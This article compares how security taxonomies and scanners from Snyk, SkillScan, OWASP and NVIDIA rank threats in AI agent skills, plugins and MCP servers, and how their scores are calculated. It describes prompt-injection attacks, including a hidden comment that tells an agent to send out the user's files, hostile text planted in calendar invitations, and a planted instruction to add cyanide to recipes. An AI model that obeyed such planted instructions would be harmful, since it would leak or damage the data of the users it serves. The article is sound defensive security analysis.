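# How Security Taxonomies Rank Threats in AI Agent Plugins and Extensions

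## What agent extensions are and what a severity ranking is for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, reading and writing files, and calling online services. Users can give it new abilities by installing extensions, which are packages usually written by other people. The common kinds are agent skills, plugins and MCP servers. Developers publish them on registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh.

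Researchers and security firms have drawn up taxonomies of the ways extensions can do harm. A taxonomy sorts the dangers into threat classes, such as prompt injection (text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions), and gives each class or pattern a severity, usually between Low and Critical. When a scanner or reviewer matches an extension to a pattern, the match is called a finding and is given the pattern's severity.

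Severity rankings exist because there are too many findings to treat alike. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills they had collected in December 2025, and the scanner reported at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of them (26.1%). A company that rejected all of these would lose a lot of useful software, and reviewing them all by hand is hardly practical. Someone has to decide which ones to block at the install gate, the check before installation, and severity is the obvious criterion.

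### What the packages contain

An agent skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The official format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires the file to start with a short header giving a name and a description. Below the header are instructions in ordinary prose, which can take any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the specification "deliciously tiny" but also heavily under-specified, which matters for security.

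A plugin is a bundle of components. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these can include skills, definitions of helper agents, MCP servers and hooks. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a set moment, such as after every edit.

An MCP server is a program that uses the Model Context Protocol to offer an agent tools (functions the model can call, such as one that sends an email), resources (data) and prompts (templates). Some servers run remotely, often under a third party's control, and others run on the user's machine. The security firm Wiz says in its *Research Briefing* that installing a local server means running arbitrary code on that machine.

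### How an agent loads and runs them

Skills load in stages to save room in the model's context, which is the text it can consider at one time. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole body of that skill's SKILL.md file. It opens further documents only if the body refers to them.

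Scripts work differently because the agent runs them and receives only their output, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, so the code never enters the context. A script can do something beyond its advertised job while the model receives only the expected output. Claude Code also lets an author write shell commands directly into SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code runs these commands and replaces them with their output before the model sees the text. An administrator can switch this feature off for most skills.

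All of this usually happens with the user's own permissions, because an agent started on a laptop is an ordinary process under that person's account, and so is every script it launches. The operating system checks the account, not who wrote the script. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you." Kapner (2026) explains in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that an installed plugin can reach the terminal, local files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

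ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran on their developers' servers, could perform only operations declared in a list, and had to pass a review before publication. Li and colleagues use them as the baseline from which later designs regressed. But few developers or users adopted them, and skills are far easier to write and can do far more.

The same skill can have different powers depending on where it runs. On Anthropic's API it runs in a container without network access, but in Claude Code it has the same network access as any other program on the computer. A severity rating based only on the skill's text doesn't account for this difference.

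### One installation, from registry to first use

An invented example makes the path easier to follow. Suppose a skill writes a summary of the user's calendar every morning. It does what its description promises, and it has four features that a careful reviewer would notice:

- (a) It puts an access token, a string of characters that opens the user's calendar account, into a shell command.
- (b) It names a software package that its script needs, without giving a version.
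- (c) It downloads fresh instructions every week from its author's server.
- (d) It reads invitations, which strangers can write.

This is version A. Version B is the same skill with a hidden comment added to the body of SKILL.md. The comment contains an instruction to send the user's files to an outside address. It does not appear when a web page displays the formatted file, but the agent reads the raw text.

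Installation starts when a user picks a skill from a list. An attacker can interfere even at this step by inflating download counts or using a name one letter away from a popular skill's, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. The registry may offer little protection. Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces require no security review, and Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server.

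Next, the loader, the part of the agent that installs skills, fetches the files. In a review of how skill registries work, Nesbitt observes that "version" tends to mean whatever is in the author's public repository at the moment of download. The local installation record typically holds a name and a version number but no fingerprint of the files. Two colleagues who install the calendar skill a week apart could therefore have different software under the same name. The loader may also call several package managers, each of which may run its own code. The package in (b) arrives through a package manager at this stage, or later, when the script first runs.

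The skill's description enters the system prompt at the start of the next session, before the user has asked for anything. A hostile instruction there would affect the agent even if nobody ever used the skill. Version B's comment is in the body, so it takes effect at first use, when the user asks for the day's summary. The agent then reads the body, runs the script with the token, and reads the invitations. Within a week, the agent also has new instructions from the author's server that no reviewer has seen.

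Harm can enter at four points along this path, which differ in who controls them and how much a reviewer can check beforehand.

| What enters | When | Who controls it | What a reviewer can see before installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Description at startup, body at first use | The author | All of the text, if the reviewer opens the raw file |
| Scripts | When the skill runs | The author | All of the code |
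| Dependencies | At installation or at a later run | The publisher of the package | The name, but not necessarily the code that will arrive |
| Content read at run time | During use | Whoever writes the page, message or invitation | Only that the skill reads such content |

Content read at run time is the hardest of these to secure. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data through separate channels. The software company Red Hat notes that no comparable control reliably separates data from instructions in a prompt.

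### Malice, flaws and risky abilities

A finding may show that somebody intends harm, that somebody was careless, or only that the extension can do something dangerous as part of its job. Version B's hidden comment is malicious because it has no innocent use. The exposed token and the package without a version are careless flaws. The author gains nothing from them, but a third party might exploit them. The ability to read invitations is risky but legitimate, since a calendar summary would be of little use without them.

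The weekly download fits none of these neatly. An honest author might use it to correct mistakes quickly, and a dishonest one might use it to replace harmless text after passing review, but the file looks the same in both cases.

Scanners run into this difficulty constantly. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, negligent code and merely dangerous patterns, and they say their detection cannot reliably tell these apart. Skills for security testing had the highest rate in their categorised sample, 67.4%, and they acknowledge that this figure mixes real vulnerabilities with the normal work of security tools. So the 26.1% is not the share of skills that are malicious. They also give a narrower figure, 5.2%, for skills with high-severity patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. But this isn't a count of malware either, because their definition of High also includes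 patterns that create an immediate risk of exploitation, whatever the author intended.

A registry should remove a malicious skill, while a skill's author should correct a flaw in it. A risky ability may need no correction if the user knows about it and the agent has suitable limits.

### Severity, likelihood, confidence and prevalence

Severity is how bad the outcome would be if a threat were carried out. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that looked like a GIF tool but ran the MedusaLocker ransomware. A ransomware infection is severe even if no criminal ever copies the method.

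Likelihood is how probable the outcome is. For example, Red Hat considers an attacker who edits skill files on the user's disk. The attacker could insert any instruction or script but would first need access to the disk, so Red Hat judges the risk to be fairly low.

Confidence is the scanner's or reviewer's estimate of how likely a finding is to be true. Liu and colleagues compared their scanner's results with hand-assigned labels and measured a precision of 86.7%, so roughly 13 of every 100 reports were false alarms. A report of credential theft can have the highest severity and still be a false alarm.

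Prevalence is how often a pattern appears. In the same collection, 13.3% of skills contained a pattern for sending data out and 11.8% contained one for gaining extra privileges. These figures are counts of patterns in files, not of thefts. They also exclude 7,353 skills whose repositories had already disappeared, and malicious skills were probably over-represented in that group.

A single severity label can easily mix up intent, likelihood and consequences. Liu and colleagues rate a package without a fixed version as Low because the omission typically reflects poor hygiene rather than malice. That rating may be sensible as a judgement about intent or likelihood, but it is much harder to defend as one about consequences, because an attacker who takes over such a package can run code with whatever permissions the script has.

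### What the user approves and what the extension can do

Li and colleagues use sets to define the consent gap, the mismatch between what a user agrees to and what an extension can then do. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The user approves the skill based on *D* and any files they have read, but the skill receives *A*. The gap is the difference, *A* \ *D*, which contains every action the skill can take but doesn't declare. For the calendar skill, *D* is something like "read the calendar and write a summary", while *A* may include reading the user's SSH keys (which log in to other machines) and deleting a project folder.

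In their account, the approval also persists across sessions, covers both reversible and irreversible actions, and is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content. The last property makes the weekly download in (c) awkward, because the user's consent to this month's instructions also covers next month's.

Li and colleagues go further and say the grant holds without confirmation of individual actions, which seems too strong for Claude Code. Anthropic says that Manual mode requires approval for certain kinds of action, and most tools that make network requests need approval by default. How much this narrows the gap depends on the user. A prompt to run a script does not show everything the script will do, and people who see many prompts stop reading them, a problem that Liu and colleagues call consent fatigue. Other modes require approval for different actions,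 and in auto mode a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Someone who has already approved shell commands and network access for the session has given away most of *A*.

The `allowed-tools` header field lists tools that the specification describes as "pre-approved". In Claude Code, the agent may use these tools without asking and can still call every other tool, so a reviewer would be wrong to read a long list as a sign of restraint. Red Hat nevertheless recommends the field as a way to limit the tools available to an agent. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read the field at all, according to Li and colleagues.

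Some abilities are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, follow them, collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but other damage, such as deleted files, is still possible.

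Version A of the calendar skill, running in Claude Code, has the whole combination. The appointments and the token are private, strangers write the invitations, and the skill can reach the network. Version A has no malicious lines, but a stranger could put the same instruction in an invitation that version B has in its hidden comment.

The three parts can come from different extensions. Skills inherit the permissions of the session they run in, and Nesbitt points out that a skill's instructions can direct a tool to read out data that the skill itself was never given. A user could assemble the trifecta by installing a mail reader and a web publishing tool that each looked unremarkable in review, without any scanner having checked the two together.

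## How the main taxonomies rank the same threats

Three rankings of the dangers in agent skills appeared in the first half of 2026. The security company Snyk (2026) published one alongside a scan of the ClawHub registry, and Liu and colleagues built another into their scanner. The third is the *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks. All three rate hidden hostile instructions in a skill at the top of their scales. Their ratings vary more for passwords and keys, and range from Low to Critical for dependencies.

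Some of that spread is real disagreement, but more of it arises because the three taxonomies use similar words for different things.

### Snyk: signs of compromise and signs of exposure

Snyk's researchers developed their taxonomy by reviewing hundreds of skills by hand. It has three levels:

- Critical: prompt injection in the skill's own text; malicious code in its scripts, such as a backdoor or a credential stealer; and suspicious downloads, for example from an unknown domain or in a password-protected archive.
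- High: insecure handling of credentials, such as putting a key into a shell command, and secrets written directly into the skill.
- Medium: reading content from third parties; unverifiable dependencies, meaning outside addresses or code that can control what the skill does when it runs; direct access to money; and changes to system services such as startup scripts.

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a longer report by the same team, explains the criterion. The Critical classes signal active compromise, while the High and Medium classes mark exposure. Reading web pages, for example, does not make a skill malicious, but it gives attackers another way in. The report gives no rule for telling High from Medium.

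Direct access to a bank or trading account is rated only Medium because it isn't inherently malicious, but an attacker who hijacked such a skill might do more damage than many of the Critical ones, so the levels don't rank threats by their consequences. The class for system services fits the criterion poorly because its description includes installing "persistent backdoor-like programs", which sounds like compromise rather than exposure, and backdoors in a skill's scripts are rated Critical.

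Snyk doesn't always follow its own severity levels either. In a separate post on leaked credentials, it reported that 283 ClawHub skills (7.1%) had "critical security flaws" that exposed keys and passwords, though its published taxonomy rates such flaws High. Snyk added that these skills were not malware.

The scan covered 3,984 skills as of early February 2026. Snyk's accounts differ on whether that number includes a sample of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but this would change little. The scanning engine combined fixed rules with several language models acting as judges. The team counted each pair of author and skill once, regardless of version, but counted a malicious skill again if it was republished under a new name. In total, 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one Critical finding. Manual checks of flagged skills confirmed 76 as malicious.

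### What the 36.82% figure means

Snyk's publications give three different meanings for its other well-known number, 1,467 skills (36.82%). A table in the Snyk post describes these as skills with a security issue of any severity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe them as skills with an issue "of another severity level", which would mean any level other than Critical. The headline of the first post reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads.

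The headline is wrong on both points. According to the post itself, 2.6% of ClawHub skills contain prompt injection, and there are 76 confirmed malicious payloads.

The choice between the other two meanings matters more for working out the size of each tier. If the figure covers every severity, 933 skills (23.4%) had only High or Medium findings. If it leaves out Critical findings, the total with any finding could be from 1,467 to 2,001 skills, or up to half the collection, because nobody outside Snyk knows how many skills fall in both groups. The first meaning is more likely because both the table and the text of the original post support it, and the later report repeats the same count with no sign of a new calculation.

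Later users have also read it that way, though not always carefully. OWASP's project page lists 1,467 "skills with security flaws", which is fair, but it also puts the 36.82% under "Registry Poisoning" in a table of active threats. That suggests an attack on more than a third of the registry, when most of these skills probably had nothing worse than a careless or risky feature.

### SkillScan: malicious, ambiguous or negligent

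Liu and colleagues rank 14 patterns that their scanner, SkillScan, looks for. They took four broad groups from existing security taxonomies: prompt injection, data exfiltration (sending data out), privilege escalation (gaining access beyond the skill's purpose) and supply chain risks. They then identified the 14 patterns by studying 500 skills.

- High, or likely malicious, has eight patterns: instructions to override the user or system, hidden instructions, instructions to send the agent's context elsewhere, harvesting of environment variables, leaking of conversations by scripts, reading of credential stores, fetching and running outside scripts, and deliberately obscured code.
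- Medium, or ambiguous, has four: subtle steering of the agent's decisions, sending collected data to a fixed outside address, searching the disk for sensitive files, and running commands with administrator rights.
- Low, or negligent, has two: asking for more permissions than the skill needs, and using packages without a fixed version.

Liu and colleagues set these levels in advance according to what they call attack potential. Each pattern has one level, and a skill takes the level of its worst pattern. A skill with an unpinned package (one without a fixed version) and a block of obscured code is therefore rated High. Nobody has to judge severity during a scan, so scans that find the same patterns always assign the same level.

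The drawback is that context cannot change a rating. Sending data to a fixed address is rated Medium whether the address belongs to a backup service or an attacker. The level names also describe the author's likely intent, not the attack potential. Administrator rights can give an attacker control of the whole machine, but requesting them is rated Medium because many legitimate installers do so.

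To check the mapping, two researchers rated the 14 patterns independently. They disagreed only on the search for sensitive files, and resolved that through discussion. Their agreement is decent evidence that the definitions are clear, but it doesn't show that the High patterns cause more harm than the others, because the researchers didn't compare their ratings with any outcomes.

Liu and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and removed duplicates, non-English skills and those with fewer than ten lines of instructions. They picked out candidates with fixed rules and machine-learning filters, then used a language model to examine each candidate in full. Of the 31,132 skills, 1,619 (5.2%) were High, 2,522 (8.1%) were Medium and 3,985 (12.8%) had only Low patterns. These add up to the 8,126 flagged skills, so each skill is counted once, at its highest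 level.

They conclude that most flagged skills had only Low patterns, but the share is 49%. Slightly more than half had something Medium or High.

The tier counts also conflict with other numbers in the paper. The two upper tiers together contain 4,141 skills. All four data exfiltration patterns are Medium or High, and 4,133 skills had at least one of them, so only eight skills in those tiers could lack one. But prompt injection is also always Medium or High, and about 120 of the 209 skills with prompt injection (58%) had no data exfiltration pattern. The discrepancy is small in a collection of 31,132 skills, but it means the tier shares are less exact than their decimal places imply.

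### OWASP: ten risks without a stated rule

OWASP ranks ten risks. The two it rates Critical are malicious skills and supply chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with the channels that deliver skills or their components to users.

Four threats rank High. Over-privileged skills have more access than their job requires, and insecure metadata means names and descriptions that nobody has verified. Unsafe deserialization means loading a configuration file in a way that lets the file run code. Weak isolation means a skill runs without a barrier between it and the rest of the computer.

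The four Medium risks are update drift, poor scanning, lack of governance, and cross-platform reuse. Update drift means that an installed skill no longer matches a version known to be good. Cross-platform reuse can strip a skill of its security settings when somebody moves it to another agent.

The June 2026 edition is version 0.5, although the project page, dated March, gives the list's version as 1.0. The ten ratings are the same in both.

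Neither explains how OWASP assigned the ratings. Each risk comes with a description, real incidents, attack scenarios and countermeasures, but no estimate of likelihood or damage. The ratings can't be inferred from the incidents either. ClawJacked, a flaw that let a malicious website take over an agent running on the visitor's computer, scored 9.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. OWASP cites it as evidence for both weak isolation, which is rated High, and update drift, which is rated Medium. It cites a Claude Code flaw with a lower score, 8.7, as evidence for supply chain compromise, which is rated Critical.

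OWASP has a sister project for numerical scoring, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which appears on the page of OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool*. OWASP doesn't connect the system's scores to the ten ratings. The ratings are best treated as the collective judgement of the people who wrote the list. That judgement may be good, but an outsider cannot reproduce it or work out what evidence would change it.

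OWASP gives no tier shares because it did not scan a collection of its own, and it cites figures from other sources instead. In its discussion of poor scanning, it credits SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, with finding vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills and likely malicious intent in 5.2%. Liu and colleagues had reported the same percentages a few months earlier, so OWASP's figures are probably the same measurement credited to a different source rather than independent confirmation.

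### Comparing the shares in the top tier

Snyk's 13.4% and Liu and colleagues' 5.2% both describe a top tier, but the two studies can't show that skills became more dangerous between December and February.

The two teams looked at different registries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk calculated their share from every skill ever hosted on ClawHub, including deleted ones, which Liu and colleagues had to leave out. Including deleted skills probably raised Snyk's share.

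The collection dates also contribute to the difference. According to OWASP, the attackers behind the ClawHavoc campaign uploaded 341 malicious skills to ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, after one collection and just before the other. Copies increase the difference further because each is counted separately. Snyk found at least one party that had generated more than 40 skills with the same design.

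A third figure comes from the company ClawSecure, which audited more than 2,890 skills for OpenClaw, the personal agent that ClawHub serves, and found High or Critical vulnerabilities in 30.6% of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities*. Such shares can vary widely, and they mean little without a list of what counts as serious.

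### The same three threats in each ranking

The table shows how each taxonomy ranks prompt injection, credential exposure and dependencies. Several cells contain more than one level because the taxonomies divide these threats differently.

| Threat | Snyk | Liu and colleagues | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical in the skill's own text; Medium for reading content that might contain it | High for three patterns; Medium for subtle steering; no pattern for reading untrusted content | No entry of its own; Critical in a malicious skill, High when hidden in metadata |
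| Credential exposure | Critical for theft by a script; High for careless handling and embedded secrets | High for reading credential stores or harvesting environment variables; no pattern for embedded secrets | No entry of its own; Critical for a credential stealer, High for an over-privileged skill that exposes keys |
| Dependencies | Medium for unverifiable ones; Critical for suspicious downloads and malicious packages | Low for an unpinned package; High for a script fetched and run from outside | Critical for supply chain compromise; High for a package that runs code during loading; Medium for update drift |

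Snyk and OWASP rate threats from Medium to Critical, while Liu and colleagues rate them from Low to High. High is the top of their scale, so a hidden instruction that SkillScan rates High is not a milder problem than one that Snyk rates Critical. If a company combined both scanners' results in one dashboard and sorted them by label, the hidden instructions SkillScan found would rank level with the hard-coded passwords Snyk found.

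With that correction, the rankings largely agree about prompt injection written into a skill. They differ over indirect injection, which arrives in content that the skill reads. Snyk treats the ability to read such content as exposure and rates it Medium. Liu and colleagues have no pattern for indirect injection because they studied only the contents of a skill's own files. OWASP's list includes it mainly as something that makes excessive permissions dangerous. Its example is a skill that should only read a database but also has permission to delete records, so hostile text can cause the agent to delete them.

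For credentials, High appears in every column but refers to different behaviour. Snyk's High covers authors who handle credentials carelessly, while theft falls under malicious code. SkillScan's High is meant for code that collects secrets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to keep credentials in environment files or vaults, but a script that follows this advice may well read its key from an environment variable, which is one of the things SkillScan's rules search for. SkillScan's language model is supposed to clear the harmless cases afterwards.

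### Why dependencies range from Low to Critical

Three quite different situations go by the name of dependency risk.

The mildest is the unpinned package, which Liu and colleagues rate Low. An attacker must still take over the package before anyone suffers.

Some skills fetch a script from an outside address and run it. Whoever controls the address can change the script at any time, so a hostile author who controls it doesn't need to take over anyone else's system. SkillScan rates this High, and Snyk usually rates it Medium.

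The most serious case is a registry, author's account or package that an attacker already controls. OWASP calls this supply chain compromise and rates it Critical. An unpinned package only creates an opportunity for an attack, while a compromise means one is already in progress, so it is defensible to rate the first Low and the second Critical.

Snyk's taxonomy does disagree with Liu and colleagues' about remote scripts. Programmers often install software by downloading a script and passing it straight to the command line, a habit known as `curl | bash`. Snyk gives this as an example of an unverifiable dependency, which it ranks at the bottom of its scale. Liu and colleagues give it as an example of their pattern for outside scripts, which they rank at the top of theirs.

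The levels differ because Snyk considers the source of the outside content, while SkillScan's mapping gives every source the same level. Snyk applies other classes when the address looks suspicious. In a sample scan that Snyk published, a disguised command that ran a script from a bare IP address produced three Critical findings. Snyk's approach is more lenient toward the official installer of a well-known project, but SkillScan's is safer if that project's website later changes hands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues seem aware of the problem. They write that skills which fetch and execute outside content are "effectively adding a backdoor", even though the taxonomy puts this behavior at its lowest level.

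The lists also rank different kinds of things, as unpinned packages show. Snyk rates individual findings, each a match in a particular skill. Liu and colleagues give each pattern a single rating that applies to all skills. OWASP rates risks to an organisation, and some of these cannot appear in a skill, such as a lack of governance, which can exist even if every installed skill is harmless.

OWASP's list covers unpinned packages under supply chain compromise, which it rates Critical. An example there labels version ranges "BAD" and recommends fixing each package by its fingerprint. The Critical rating applies to the compromise, not to every missing version number, and pinning is one of six measures against it. Fixing versions by fingerprint is also the first countermeasure under update drift, which is rated Medium, though there it applies to whole skills. Anyone who copies an entry's rating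 onto a scanner's finding will therefore get Critical or Medium, depending on which entry they use.

Registries often reduce many findings to a single risk level. A page on skills.sh (2026) shows Snyk's results for a skill that checks other skills for malware. The results include a Medium finding for fetching third-party content and an overall risk level of Critical.

The calendar skill from earlier shows how much results can differ for the same skill. Under Snyk's taxonomy, Version A would be High because it puts the access token into a shell command. Downloading instructions weekly and reading invitations would each be Medium. The package without a version might produce no finding, since Snyk's examples of unverifiable dependencies are remote scripts, dynamic imports and remote instructions.

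SkillScan's patterns give a less certain result. The unpinned package is rated Low, and no pattern covers reading invitations. The weekly download resembles the High pattern for outside scripts, but that pattern covers code and the skill downloads prose. The whole skill is High if instructions for an agent count as code, or if the way the script obtains the token counts as credential access. Otherwise it is Low.

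Version B is easier to classify. Its hidden comment puts it in the top tier of both taxonomies, and it falls under malicious skills in OWASP's list.

### MCP servers and ChatGPT plugins

All three rankings concern skills. Li and colleagues compare more broadly, grading the mechanisms for extending an agent instead of individual threats. They rate ChatGPT Plugins, MCP and Agent Skills on eight security properties, using four levels of exposure, and record how hard it is to write an extension of each kind.

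Their criteria are more explicit than most. A property is mitigated if the design prevents the problem, partially exposed if protection depends on the agent software behaving correctly, and exposed if nothing enforces protection. It is critically exposed, the worst level, if the design also increases the danger by making it the default, hiding it from the user or giving it special authority.

ChatGPT Plugins are rated as mitigated for all eight threats. Plugins declared their operations and were reviewed before publication. Consent was also narrow, because users turned plugins on for one conversation at a time.

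MCP falls in between. Li and colleagues rate it only partially exposed on the separation of data from instructions, because its servers describe their tools in a structured format with defined inputs. They rate it exposed on marketplace review, because anyone can distribute a server without a review. Its grades for where the code runs, how well it is isolated and what it can reach range from partially exposed to exposed, depending on the product.

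Agent skills are critically exposed on two properties: they mix instructions with data, and approval remains in effect once granted. Their exposure on isolation and permissions ranges from partial to critical, depending on the product.

These grades can't be converted into severity ratings for findings. A badly isolated MCP server may be harmless, and a ChatGPT plugin could still mishandle the data a user sends it.

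Li and colleagues also list 19 attack scenarios against skills, which they chose not to rank by severity. They instead label each scenario by where the weakness originates, how strong the public evidence is, and whether anyone can fix the weakness without changing the specification. A registry operator can act directly on the last label, for example by requiring a review before publication, but it cannot separate instructions from data in SKILL.md.

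## How a severity score is calculated

A taxonomy rates individual patterns, but a registry has to make decisions about whole extensions, which may match a dozen patterns or none. Some scanners score an extension by its worst finding. Others add up the findings, weight each one by confidence, or have a language model fill in a questionnaire. The scoring systems security teams use for ordinary software start with questions about how an attack would work.

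### The worst finding sets the level

Many scanners, including SkillScan, start from a table that assigns each pattern a fixed severity level. Some scanners reuse parts of these tables. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the documentation for its scanner, lists 64 patterns. Fourteen match SkillScan's and have identical levels, and NVIDIA cites Liu and colleagues' study as its research background. NVIDIA added the other 50 patterns and a Critical level, which it gives to eight patterns. These include any direct call to `exec()`, a Python function that runs text as code, whether the text comes from a stranger's web page or the author's own files.

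SkillScan then gives the whole package the level of its worst pattern. *Not All Malicious Is Equal* (Scout, 2026) describes a marketplace that adopted a numerical form of this rule to score malicious intent. The worst malicious finding sets the score at 5 if it is Low, 20 if Medium, 50 if High and 100 if Critical. Previously, any malicious finding scored 100, so a hidden sponsor keyword scored the same as a lasting backdoor in several code editors.

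Under the highest-finding rule, no number of trivial findings can outweigh a grave one. But the rule doesn't account for combinations of findings. SkillScan rates both searching the disk for sensitive files and sending collected data to a fixed outside address as Medium. A skill that does both appears to be stealing data, but its level is still Medium. The rule also misses Willison's lethal trifecta for the same reason.

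### Adding the findings up

SkillSpector uses addition instead. According to NVIDIA's documentation, each Critical finding adds 50 points, each High 25, each Medium 10 and each Low 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the total goes up by 30%:

score = (50 × Critical + 25 × High + 10 × Medium + 5 × Low) × 1.3

A score of up to 20 is Low and "safe", and 21 to 50 is Medium and calls for caution. A score of 51 to 80 is High and 81 to 100 is Critical, and the recommendation for both is not to install the skill.

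Adding up the findings accounts for combinations of problems, but it also means that several minor ones can produce a high score. Suppose a skill has no scripts and six Medium findings: no limit on output size, no limit on resource use, an overly broad trigger, generic trigger words, a wildcard in its permissions and an unmaintained package. It scores 60, and the recommendation is not to install it. A skill without scripts whose only finding is Critical scores 50, and the recommendation is caution. Under NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, publishers should block a release over any Critical or High finding until someone fixes or formally accepts it, so the company's guidance and its package score can lead to different decisions about the same skill.

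The effect can be far larger in a scanner that sets no upper limit on scores. Scan results on ramimac.me include two tools that the reviewer judged harmless: a database tool with 251 findings and a score of 700, and a malware detector with 126 findings and a score of 720. The scores appear to be sums, and a long manual full of example commands is enough to produce a high one.

SkillSpector's real calculation seems to be more careful than its documentation. GreenNode, a cloud company, traced the arithmetic through the code of a copy of the scanner, version 2.8.1. In that code, each finding contributes

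points × repeat weight × confidence × 1.3 (only if the finding is in an executable file)

The repeat weight is 1 for the first match of a rule, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Later matches add nothing. GreenNode's test case is a cooking skill that contains both a hidden instruction to add cyanide to every recipe and a script that sends passwords and keys to an outside server. Its six findings total 93.5, which the code rounds down to 93. The documented formula would give 149.5, which is over the limit of 100.

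Weighting repeated findings deals with the 251-findings problem, though many different small findings can still add up. It doesn't help with a single Critical finding. The cyanide line contributes 47.5 points, so a skill with no other findings would get only a caution.

The documentation is not a reliable source for exact numbers. Its sample report shows a score of 78 for a skill with two High findings, but the documented formula gives 65 and the formula in the code gives 59. The sample is labeled version 0.1.0, so it may be left over from an older method.

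### Discounting for doubt

Trustabl makes a scanner for agent code and MCP tools. Trustabl's *Policy index* gives a score for every rule, using the formula

risk = severity weight × confidence × 100

The weights are 0.15 for Low, 0.40 for Medium and 0.70 for High. The weighted score resembles an expected loss and is a sensible way to order repairs. If two flaws are equally serious, the developer should probably look first at the one more likely to be real.

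The resulting rankings can look odd, though. In the rules for MCP tools, a network call without a time limit is rated High with a confidence of 0.85, so it scores 59.5. A tool that fetches any address its caller supplies is also rated High, but with a confidence of 0.60, so it scores 42.0. The second flaw ranks lower even though it may let an attacker reach private systems inside a company's network, while the missing time limit may leave a program hanging.

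With these weights, a High finding scores below a fully certain Medium one if its confidence is below 57% (0.40 / 0.70). In Trustabl's MCP rules, even the least certain High rule scores above every Medium one, but the order could easily reverse in a skill scanner that used the same formula. If such a scanner gave version B's hidden comment a confidence of 50%, the comment would score 35, while a certain but minor Medium finding would score 40. The formula would rank a possible theft of the user's files lower because it is uncertain, even though that uncertainty is why a human should review it.

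Reporting severity and confidence separately lets readers judge each one. ClawHub's *Skill Scorer*, a registry page for a skill that reviews other skills, shows both values from the scanner SkillSpector. One finding is rated High with 95% confidence because the skill's description is so broad that the agent might load the skill at the wrong time. A reader can accept that the scanner is almost certainly right about the wording and still doubt that vague wording deserves a High rating.

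### Scoring by a language model

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, have a language model read all of a skill's files and rate it from 0 to 3 on five questions:

- Instruction fidelity risk (IFR): how easily can outside text change what the skill does?
- Data gravity (DG): how sensitive is the data it handles?
- Action irreversibility (AI): can the user undo its actions?
- Blast radius (BR): how many people or systems could it harm?
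- Chain amplification (CA): how much more dangerous does it become alongside other skills?

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) combines the answers:

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

The weights add up to 9 and the highest rating is 3, so a skill's maximum weighted total is 27. Dividing the total by 2.7 converts it to a scale from 0 to 10. The Critical range starts at 9.0, High at 7.0 and Medium at 4.0.

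Unlike the pattern methods, SARS directly scores combinations and consequences. But Hossain and colleagues chose its weights by judgement. They checked the weights by comparing the scores with equally weighted ones for one average profile (6.65 against 6.59) and one real skill (8.0 both times), which is weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

A skill that harms only its own user has a blast radius of 0, which limits its score to 21 / 2.7, or 7.8. Such a skill can never be rated Critical, even if it empties the user's bank account.

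A bigger concern is that the score depends on which model answers the questions. Hossain and colleagues ran four models on 100 skills, 78 of them confirmed as malicious. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 95% as vulnerable and gave a mean score of 5.06, while Mixtral-8x7B flagged 35% and gave a mean of 1.74. All four are fairly old open models, and newer ones might agree more closely. Still, a SARS score means little without the name of the judging model, which the public leaderboard does record.

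They also report that their judge caught all 78 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the other 22. But their results table gives a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms.

### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Most security teams already have a scale for software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international forum of incident response teams called FIRST, scores a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions:

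- Can the attacker strike over the internet, or only from a nearby network or the machine itself?
- How hard is the attack, and does it depend on special conditions?
- What privileges does the attacker need beforehand?
- Does a user have to do something?
- How badly would the attack damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system?
- How badly would it damage the same three things on other systems?

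A standard calculation turns the answers into a score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

Changing one answer can move a flaw to another severity band. Two of OWASP's ten published worked examples differ only in the privileges the attacker needs. The flaw that anyone can exploit scores 9.3 (Critical), while the one that requires an ordinary user account scores 8.7 (High).

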